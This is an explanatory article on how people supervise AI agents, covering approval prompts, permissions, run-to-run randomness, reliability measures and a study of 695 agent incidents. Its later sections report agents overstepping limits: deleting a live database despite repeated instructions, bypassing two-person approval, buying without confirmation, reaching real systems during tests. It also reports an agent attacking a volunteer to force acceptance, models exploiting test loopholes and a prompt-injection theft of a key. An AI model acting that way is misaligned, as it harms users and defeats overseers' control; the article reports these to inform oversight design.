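# Human supervision of AI agents and the design of interfaces for it

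## What an AI agent does and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a user's goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions itself. In current agents, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) chooses the actions. This is usually a language model like those behind ChatGPT. A chatbot returns text and leaves the reader to decide what to do with it, while an agent can also run commands on a computer, edit files, send email and navigate websites.

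People supervise an AI agent by reading its plan, approving or refusing particular actions, watching it run, stopping it, and checking or reversing the results. Companies that sell agents build screens and settings for these tasks, and researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use software) test whether users catch errors with them.

Engineers worked on a similar arrangement decades before language models. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) described operators of power plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles as supervisors of a computer that did the detailed controlling. They divided the operators' work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience. By the late 1990s, the idea of sharing initiative between person and software was being applied to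 office software. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* presented LookOut, a calendar assistant that estimated from an incoming email how likely the user was to want a meeting scheduled. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

### One task from start to finish

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies Magentic-UI, a web agent that Microsoft built for research. It uses buying museum tickets online as an example, and the task is small enough to follow from start to finish. Suppose a user asks the agent for two adult tickets to the science museum this Saturday, from the museum's own website, for no more than $60.

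What happens next is a cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, the coding agent of the company OpenAI, and describes the same loop as the heart of every AI agent. On the ticket task it runs like this:

1. The software around the model assembles a prompt, the text that the model will work from. It contains the user's request, standing instructions from the developer, and a list of tools, with a description of each and the details the model must supply to use it.
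2. The model generates a response. This is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action by other software. Here the first tool call is to open the museum's website.
3. The software runs the tool call, and the browser loads the page.
4. The software adds the result, such as the text of the page or a screenshot, to the end of the prompt.
5. The model receives the longer prompt and generates the next tool call, perhaps a click on "Tickets".

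The cycle repeats for the calendar, the number of visitors and the payment form. It ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls first.

The agent leaves behind more than that final message. With Codex, the main product is often the changed code on the user's machine, and with the tickets it is an order in the museum's system and a charge on a card. The message "I bought two tickets for Saturday" is text from the model, and it can be false. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the help page for an agent built into Chrome, warns of mistakes such as confirming that a task is done when it is unfinished.

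A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the prompt grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost in the summary. Buying two museum tickets probably won't make the prompt too long, but on a longer errand a condition like "only from the museum's own website" could be lost, and the user would have no particular reason to suspect it.

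### Model, software, tools and permissions

The model cannot open a web page or spend money by itself. It can only generate a request for another program to do so. Developers call that program the harness. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The harness runs the loop, supplies the tools and applies the permissions, which are rules for which tool calls can go ahead without a person's approval, which need approval, and which are blocked. Claude Code users can write these rules for individual tools and commands. The harness checks the rules that deny an action first, then those that require asking the user, then those that allow it, and applies the first rule that matches.

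Permission to visit a website is separate from permission to act on it. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* makes this distinction explicit for an agent that uses a browser on a remote computer. The user can let the agent open a museum's website every time without asking, but it is still supposed to stop for confirmation before making a booking or a payment.

A limit that the harness enforces holds whatever text the model generates, while one set in the prompt or through training holds only as far as the model follows it. Codex uses both kinds. A sandbox, a closed-off area with restricted access to files and networks, confines the commands that Codex runs through its own command-line tool, and the prompt includes instructions on when to ask the user for permission. Bolin adds that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

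OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the announcement of an earlier web agent, described training the agent to ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. AARP, the American organization for older people, recounts how Operator then spent $31 on a dozen eggs without approval while Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, was using it. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it does mean that a confirmation step in a product description is weaker evidence that a person will be asked than a rule the model cannot skip.

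### Four moments to act

A person can intervene in the ticket purchase before the agent starts, before it takes a particular action, while it is running, or after it finishes. The timing affects what the person can see and how hard it is to correct a mistake.

A misread request is easiest to correct before the agent starts work. Google's agent displays a plan and waits for the user to click a start button, and Google advises users to check that the plan reflects their prompt, the page they were on and their personal details. If the plan for the museum visit involves a ticket reseller, or next Saturday instead of this one, the user can correct it in a sentence, with nothing to undo. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also give the choice of seller as an example of a useful change to a plan. But a plan made before the agent opens the museum's website can't include information found only there,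 such as a closure that weekend. Some products also skip plan approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the older version of its browser agent presents a plan for approval, while the newer one may ask the user a question or two before it begins.

The next opportunity comes just before a particular action, usually through an approval prompt, which is a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action. Approval prompts suit cases where a single wrong step would have serious consequences. The museum's payment page shows the date, the number of tickets and the total together. A buyer who sees that the date is a Sunday can refuse and lose only a minute. Once the purchase goes through, the buyer has to request a refund or lose what the tickets cost.

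Companies handle this last click differently. OpenAI's cloud browser requests confirmation in the chat and then pays. Google's agent may hand the browser to the user to finalize a financial transaction. Anthropic prohibits its browser agent from making purchases, even when the user has switched off every approval, so a person has to buy the tickets. This is the least convenient arrangement, but the buyer makes the payment directly instead of approving a request.

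Approval works less well for mistakes that don't show in the action under review. A reseller's payment page for the right date looks ordinary, and a buyer who checks only the date and the total could miss that it belongs to the wrong seller. Approving every action is also impractical, because most of the clicks on the way to the payment page are harmless and each request takes some of the buyer's attention. Partly for this reason, software can review actions instead of a person. In the automatic mode of Anthropic's browser agent, the default in the newer version, the system checks each action for safety, blocks those it classes as unsafe and involves the user only when needed.

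While the agent is running, a person can stop an error that grows with every step, often with little effort. For example, the agent may click back and forth in a calendar without selecting a date, or go to an unrelated site and start entering the user's email address. Stopping it early avoids wasted steps and limits the personal data the site receives. The person can also take over, select the date and hand the task back to the agent.

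How a user interrupts an agent affects how soon the interruption takes effect. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the tool call in progress. The user can also type a correction while the agent keeps working, but the model receives it only after the current tool calls finish. In a web agent with the same design, a typed "not Sunday" could arrive after the payment had gone through.

These interventions all require someone to be present. OpenAI says a benefit of its cloud browser is that it keeps working after the user closes the computer, pausing when it needs input, sign-in or confirmation. Google tells users that monitoring their tasks is the most important protection they have. Both statements are vendor guidance, and neither shows that a user who does watch will notice a wrong date.

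After the run, the easiest mistakes to correct are those the person can still reverse, along with omissions that appear only in the finished result. If the user had asked the agent only to put the tickets in a cart, adding a missing second ticket would take seconds. Google lists wrong quantities and forgotten items among its agent's typical errors. A sensible buyer will compare the museum's confirmation email with the original request rather than rely on the agent's closing message. Many agents also provide a trace, a record of the agent's steps, stated reasons, tool calls and results, which can help explain how the order came about. But once the museum has taken payment for the wrong day, checking can reveal the mistake but not undo it. Changing one word in the plan would have prevented the loss, whereas recovering the money now depends on the museum's refund policy. Google states that users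 are responsible for what its agent does, including unexpected purchases.

### Checkpoints, snapshots and the loop

Holding an action back and reversing it later need separate names, but the industry sometimes uses "checkpoint" for both. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human-in-the-loop checkpoint as a review point where the running program pauses to obtain human permission, clarification or other input. More generally, a checkpoint is a point where the agent pauses, or its work waits, until a person or another check has reviewed it. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code instead uses "checkpoint" for a point to which the user can restore files or the conversation. "Snapshot" is a clearer name for a saved state of files or data.

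Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so a user who dislikes the edit can undo it. Anthropic cautions that this does not extend to actions on remote systems such as databases. The museum's order system is also remote, so a snapshot on the buyer's side will not cancel the order. For this purchase, a checkpoint before payment is much more useful than an undo function.

Human-in-the-loop means that a person takes part in the system's operation, for example by approving actions before they take effect. Human-on-the-loop means that the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can step in. The ticket buyer is in the loop when approving the payment and on the loop when watching the browser with a stop button in reach, and may switch between the two within a few minutes. Some writers also use the term AI-in-the-loop, where the person makes the decisions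 and the AI supports the person's process.

A control is useful only to someone who has noticed a reason to use it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use the museum ticket example to point out that users must find an error and work out what it is before they can correct it. A stop button doesn't help a buyer who wrongly believes the museum is open on Saturday. Sheridan and Hennessy similarly wrote in 1984 that the supervisor of a complex, partly automatic system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once. They wanted such systems to provide all the information needed for a decision, and no more.

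A buyer who studies the agent's plan, approves every click, watches the browser throughout and then audits the order spends more effort than it would take to make the purchase by hand. Designers therefore have to choose when to ask for a person's attention, and users have to choose when to give it. Both need evidence about which of these steps are the ones where a person's attention changes the outcome.

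## Why the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time

A buyer who gives an agent the museum request twice, word for word, may get Saturday tickets the first time and Sunday tickets the second. The website may have changed in between, for instance because Saturday sold out. But the agent can also act differently when nothing outside it has changed, because current agents are stochastic, or partly random, and can produce different outputs from the same input. The source and size of this variation determine how much a person can learn from watching one good run.

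### How a model picks its next word

A language model generates text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token according to them. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through one such step for a customer-service agent handling a refund. They reduce the vocabulary to four options with invented scores: look up the order (2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). The software converts each score z to a probability by computing exp(z/T) and dividing it by the sum of these values over all the options. T is the temperature, a setting that developers can often adjust.

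| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, this agent looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and denies the request outright in about two. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the top option, and a higher one spreads it out. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero in the formula, so at that setting software usually just picks the highest-scoring token every time.

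The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. A developer can therefore reproduce a sampled run exactly by keeping the seed, model, input and computing conditions the same, but users of a commercial service rarely control all of these.

### Why a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

The same prompt can produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero, which removes the random draw. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

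The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. To use its hardware efficiently, a server processes requests from several users together as a batch. The order of the additions depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The same question can therefore produce slightly different scores at quiet and busy times.

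Such differences change the output only where the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices on 32,640 steps when it ran alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 steps, and each time the two leading scores had been less than 0.05 apart. In a coarser number format that is common in deployed systems, it changed in 320 steps, or about 1%. An answer has many steps, and one change is enough to alter it. On a set of math problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. The models were far smaller than those behind commercial agents, so these rates may not apply to those agents.

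Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with the new routines instead of 26. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software packages that companies use to serve models have begun to adopt such routines.

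### How a few tokens become a different errand

In a chatbot, the choice between "Queens" and "New York City" is harmless. But an agent's tokens may form a tool call, whose result goes into the prompt for the next step. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that asks for customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The queries differ by a few tokens but return different customers, and everything the agent does afterward builds on that list. On the museum errand, one run might search for "science museum tickets" and open the museum's own site, while another adds "cheap" and opens a reseller's.

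The outside world changes between runs in ways that no model setting can prevent. Sessions sell out, prices change and pages fail to load. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing a random seed doesn't keep a webpage the same, so a second run repeats the first only if someone has also frozen or recorded the agent's surroundings.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested agents with ten simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. It ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The runs mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1) but filled in the details less consistently (0.69). When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. But even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average,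 so the first two steps made up most of the run, and the 60% figure doesn't show that the opening of a task needs the closest supervision.

Agents got the task right 90.2% of the time when their sequence of tools was stable from run to run, compared with 61.2% when it was less stable. Variation in the details had no significant relationship with correctness, apparently because most of it was in phrasing or format. But a detail can still matter, such as the date on a payment form when an agent buys a ticket. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind current ones.

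### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two similarly named measures for repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for work where customers need the right outcome every time. Pass@k fits programming better because automatic tests can pick out a working solution from several attempts.

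To estimate either one, a tester runs a task n times and counts the successes, c. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a, the standard estimators for one task are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The tester then averages the results over all tasks.

Take an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, with k = 2. There are 28 ways to pick two runs out of eight. Only one of those pairs consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or 0.96. Fifteen pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. A vendor could truthfully say that the agent almost always gets there within two tries. A customer who needs it to work today and again tomorrow has little better than an even chance. (Simply squaring 6/8 gives 0.56. Counting pairs corrects the slight overestimate that comes from squaring a success rate measured on few runs.)

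With k = 1, both measures reduce to the ordinary success rate, which doesn't show a supervisor whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 75% of runs. The first always solves the same three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^8 is 75%. The second has a 75% chance of solving any task on each run, so its pass^8 is 10%. Users can learn which tasks the first agent can't do and keep those for themselves, but they have to check every run of the second.

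Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two kinds of variation mathematically. They assume that a given agent has a fixed success probability on each task and that attempts are independent. Under these assumptions, more attempts give a more precise estimate of the success rate on the tested tasks but don't reduce the uncertainty about other tasks. For example, running the museum purchase a thousand times reveals little about how the agent would handle a theater booking.

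An agent can also get consistent scores without being competent. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) shows that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench, no matter how many repeated attempts had to succeed. In the tasks it passed, the correct outcome left the database unchanged, and the scoring did not check whether the agent had done any work.

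### A hundred steps at 99%

Chance also matters within a single run, because a long task gives the agent many opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right with a probability of 0.99, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the agent fails at most such tasks.

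Now suppose a person reviews the work after every 20 steps. The probability that a 20-step segment has no errors is 0.99^20, or about 0.818. If the reviewer catches and repairs a share d of the faulty segments, the probability that a segment is correct after review is 0.818 + 0.182d. The task has five segments, so its probability of success is (0.818 + 0.182d)^5.

| | Reviewer repairs 15% (d = 0.15) | Reviewer repairs 80% (d = 0.8) |
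|---|---|---|
| Review every 20 steps | 43% | 83% |
| Review every 10 steps | 43% | 82% |

A reviewer who repairs 80% of faulty segments more than doubles the success rate. One who repairs 15% interrupts the work five times and raises the rate from 37% to 43%. Reviewing twice as often changes almost nothing, because the reviewer still sees each faulty step only once. Extra reviews could make a difference by changing d, the reviewer's catch rate, which would rise if shorter segments were easier to check and fall if the reviewer got tired. Only experiments with real reviewers can measure d. For comparison, an agent with 99.9% reliability per step would reach a 90% success rate without review.

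Real errors don't fit these assumptions, partly because they tend to cluster. If nine tasks in ten are easy and the agent gets every step right on them, but only 90% of steps right on the tenth, it averages 99% per step. Yet it completes about 90% of its tasks, not 37%. Agents also correct themselves. One that clicks on the wrong date can notice it on the next page, go back and make the right purchase. An agent can therefore make hundreds of tool calls and still finish the job.

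One mistake can make later ones more likely. An agent that has misread "this Saturday" will check every later page against the wrong date. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things leading systems struggled with. Models have improved since, but how errors build up over a long run is still poorly measured, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its open research questions.

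The calculation also assumes an ideal reviewer, whose repairs are complete, add no new mistakes and arrive in time. A review after step 20 comes too late for a buyer whose agent paid at step 12. A reviewer who overlooks a plausible wrong date once will probably overlook it again at the next review.

### How consistent agents were in 2026

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. The benchmarks were GAIA, whose 165 questions require browsing the web and handling files, and a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that leaves out those with known errors. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so their results may understate the variation in ordinary use.

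Rabanser and colleagues scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, as do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. The scoring rule may also explain part of this pattern, since a weak model that reliably fails a task gets a perfect score.

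*ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running inside Claude Code, attempted each of 107 tasks three times. It solved 47 of them at least once, but only 14 all three times. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and only one all three times.

An agent's average success rate over many tasks can hold steady while individual tasks switch between success and failure. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, GPT-5.4's overall success rate changed very little across three complete reruns, with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points. That stability is reassuring for someone ranking models, but it doesn't help a person who needs the agent to do one particular task.

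The newest results are much better, but they come from a narrower kind of task. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether customer-service agents carry out a specific action, such as canceling an order, once a person has approved it. Three models from late 2026 did so in 97.9% of 3,300 runs. In a further test, GPT-6.1-Sol attempted 20 tasks five times each. It completed 96 of the 100 runs, but only 17 tasks on all five attempts. Deng and colleagues chose these tasks partly because of earlier results on them, so they are not a typical sample. When the prompt restated exactly what the person had approved, all 100 runs succeeded, though the improvement involved only three tasks and could be luck.

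Some failed runs are easier to notice than others. *ARIA* (2026), a system in which an AI agent tests the touchscreen software in cars, ran six test scenarios five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. A person can see that these runs failed and restart them. It is harder to notice that an agent has placed an order for the wrong day, because the confirmation looks much like a correct one.

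### Whether randomness is the real problem

Human workers are inconsistent too. An assistant who books museum visits all year will occasionally pick a wrong date, and a sensible employer responds by checking large payments rather than watching every click. Inconsistency alone is therefore a weak reason to treat agents differently. It matters more whether anyone reviews the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone.

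They also address the objection that good enough models will be reliable automatically. The objection is right about an agent that always succeeds, since such an agent is perfectly consistent. But if an agent sometimes fails, its failures add up over many runs. At the 97.9% completion rate that Deng and colleagues measured, an agent doing one such job every working day would leave about five unfinished in a year.

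Running an agent several times and taking the majority answer can reduce this variation. If an agent is right 75% of the time and its wrong answers don't coincide more often than chance, the majority of three independent runs is right about 84% of the time. But voting reinforces whatever answer is most common. If the agent is right 40% of the time and the wrong runs agree with one another, the majority of three is right 35% of the time. Results also vary when the vote is repeated. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026), models answered 181 difficult questions in each of five rounds, voting over five samples per question. One model scored 18.8% in one round and 26.5% in another.

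A model can answer a question five times and keep the most common answer without consequences, but an agent that buys tickets three times places three orders. A developer can instead have several runs vote on a plan or on the next tool call before it takes effect, so that the agent makes the purchase only once. This takes several times as much computing.

Even a fully deterministic agent would need supervision if it had undiscovered faults. It might misread "this Saturday" the same way every time. Determinism would make that fault easier to reproduce and fix, but only for the same request in the same surroundings. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a task without changing its meaning considerably affected some models' success. People seldom phrase a request the same way twice, so a deterministic agent could still look erratic to its user.

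Because an agent's behavior is partly random, passing a test does not guarantee that the next run will succeed, even when the request and the website are the same. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of completing five trial purchases without a mistake. Even after twenty successes in a row, the failure rate could still be almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In 100 runs per model, Deng and colleagues never saw an agent carry out an action that a person had refused, but the upper end of their confidence interval was still 3.7%.

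The same problem affects repairs. A developer who reruns a failed task may see it succeed and learn nothing about the fault, so Hydari and Iqbal recommend keeping a complete trace of each run, not just the final answer. A string of good purchases gives the ticket buyer a reason to watch the clicks less closely, but it doesn't show that the date on today's payment page is right.

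## Failures that cannot be listed in advance

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails at tasks that somebody thought to test. After release, people give it other tasks, on websites and computers that its developers have never seen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this gap is inherent to agents. Agents are useful because they can work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take or every way those actions might go wrong.

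Even a short task can allow too many sequences of actions to test them all. If an agent has ten reasonable options at each step, a 20-step task allows 10^20 sequences, and testing a million of them per second would take about three million years. Most differences between sequences are harmless, so testers work with samples, but samples are poor at ruling out rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes serious damage in fewer than one run in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without any serious damage. An agent that passed this test and then handled a million tasks a day could still cause serious damage almost 100 times a day. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing an agent over many steps costs much more than testing single answers, and that most organizations using agents can't afford reliable coverage.

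Even 30,000 clean runs are reassuring only if the tests resemble real use. The museum may redesign its payment page the week after the agent's release. The model may also act differently in a test. Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave than to test what it can do.

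A tester also has to recognize a failure. An automatic check can look for deleted files, but people often ask agents to delete files. The same command can be correct in one conversation and disastrous in another, depending on what the user wanted.

### Twelve kinds of failure in 695 incidents

Researchers can at least collect failures after they happen and look for patterns. Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). They started with two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products by name, incidents tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates.

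The researchers then checked each candidate against the news reports behind it and excluded 255, leaving 695 incidents. Of those excluded, 135 did not involve an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved harm that did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. Their definition of an agent is broad, so the remaining incidents involve chatbots, Alexa speakers and a Tesla on Autopilot as well as coding and web agents.

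Two of the researchers described 200 randomly chosen incidents in their own words and grouped the descriptions. The team revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds and ended with 12 failure modes in three stages. An incident can count toward several modes. The researchers also coded each incident for autonomy, which is low when a person is involved each time the AI contributes, and high when the agent leads and the person only delegates the task, approves proposals or observes. They coded 453 incidents as low and 242 as high.

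| Stage | Failure mode | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear role: people don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it is acting | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility: users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 | 19 |
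| | Insufficient control: users can't easily pause, redirect or restrict the agent | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation: the agent goes beyond what the user understood the task to include | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
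| | Failed intervention or handoff: an attempt to stop the agent or transfer control doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair: people can't undo the action, correct the result or get a remedy | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavioral drift: behavior moves away from the agent's role or the user's current wishes | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextended authority: permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
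| | Unhealthy dependency: people come to rely on the AI for support, judgment or work they used to manage themselves | 49 | 5 |

Every failure mode occurs at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. At low autonomy, an undetected failure might be a false statement that a person passes on. For example, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report containing invented references, which an outside academic noticed after publication. At high autonomy, the error can already be in a running system. An agent made by the company Lovable wrote an access check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications were released with the flaw.

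Of all the failure modes, "no timely intervention" had the largest share of cases at high autonomy. In 54 of its 60 cases, the agent was working largely on its own. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. No one watching could have responded in time, so only a limit set beforehand or a pause before the deletion would have helped.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the agent as well as on the model. OpenAI's Operator, for example, bought eggs when a user had asked it to find cheap ones. A version that could only report its findings would have returned a list.

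The counts are a poor measure of how often agents fail. They come from publicly reported cases, which probably overrepresent severe harm, consumer products and stories in English. Mistakes caught inside a company rarely appear, so the cases where supervision worked are largely missing. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed around 230 in all. All 23 fitted the existing modes.

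The comparison between low and high autonomy has weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent, so they also involve newer products. The researchers derived the modes from mostly low-autonomy cases, which makes it less surprising that the same modes covered the high-autonomy cases. The high-autonomy band combines users who approved a plan beforehand with users who saw only a summary afterward, so the comparison can't show whether approval helped.

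Wang and colleagues also argue that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than whether one occurs. Their data don't establish this, because their collection contains only failures. Without a count of the tasks that went well, nobody can tell whether closer human involvement makes failures rarer.

Designers can still use the 12 modes by asking, for each one, what the user would see and could do. But the modes don't predict particular events. In one incident, a user asked Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, to tidy a desktop and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. "Limited visibility" describes that loss well, but a tester working from the list would still have had to think of testing whether a user could lose photographs this way.

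### Four causes of dangerous actions

The modes describe what happened between the agent and the people around it, but they don't explain why the agent acted as it did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

One such failure is overeager help, in which the agent understands the user's goal but does more to reach it than the user would approve. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only those on the local machine. Anthropic calls such behavior tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

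An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as taking a shared resource for one used only in testing. Accidents happen in ordinary office work too. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* recounts how William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to find a message saying that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes. He recovered them from an online backup.

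An agent can also follow instructions that an outsider has planted in the material it reads, known as prompt injection. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, a Japanese article about accidents with coding agents, cites a case reported by the security company Kaspersky. In that case, an agent read an email with hidden instructions and sent an outsider a private key, which works much like a password.

The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not then seeing this in practice. The nearest public example may be an agent that submitted code to a volunteer-run software project. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Anthropic (2026) describes the episode as a real-world warning sign. The example is imperfect because the agent was still trying to get its code accepted.

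Blocking the action prevents the damage whatever the cause, but some causes are easier for a supervisor to notice than others. A ticket agent that opens the user's email after reading a web page has visibly left its task. An overeager agent, however, appears to be making progress, and a supervisor who doesn't know what the user meant won't see anything wrong.

### What a person could have seen or stopped

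In July 2025, during a freeze on all changes, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of a software conference. According to @IT, he had told the agent 11 times in plain language not to change anything, and the deletion destroyed more than 1,200 records. The agent had reasoned that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

Lemkin had foreseen the danger and warned of it repeatedly, but he learned of the deletion only afterward. A request for approval would have let him refuse, and an account without permission to alter live data would have prevented the deletion even if nobody was watching. His 11 instructions existed only in the prompt, so nothing stopped the model from ignoring them.

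The facts of the second case are disputed. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. The Financial Times reported that Kiro's changes caused a 13-hour outage. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent had inherited the engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, and decided to delete and recreate the environment.

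Amazon attributes the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon also says the report of a second incident affecting AWS is entirely false, but Wang and colleagues, working from incident reports, treat the outage as at least the second of its kind.

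In both accounts, the engineer had too much access. The Decoder reports that, according to Amazon, the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson adds that by default Kiro requests authorization before any action. Amazon's statement does not specify whether anyone approved the deletion. A second engineer would have had a good chance of stopping it, because deleting a whole environment is an unusual way to fix a minor bug. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems.

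The 2026 cases happened during safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. According to the prompts, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and the models gained access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

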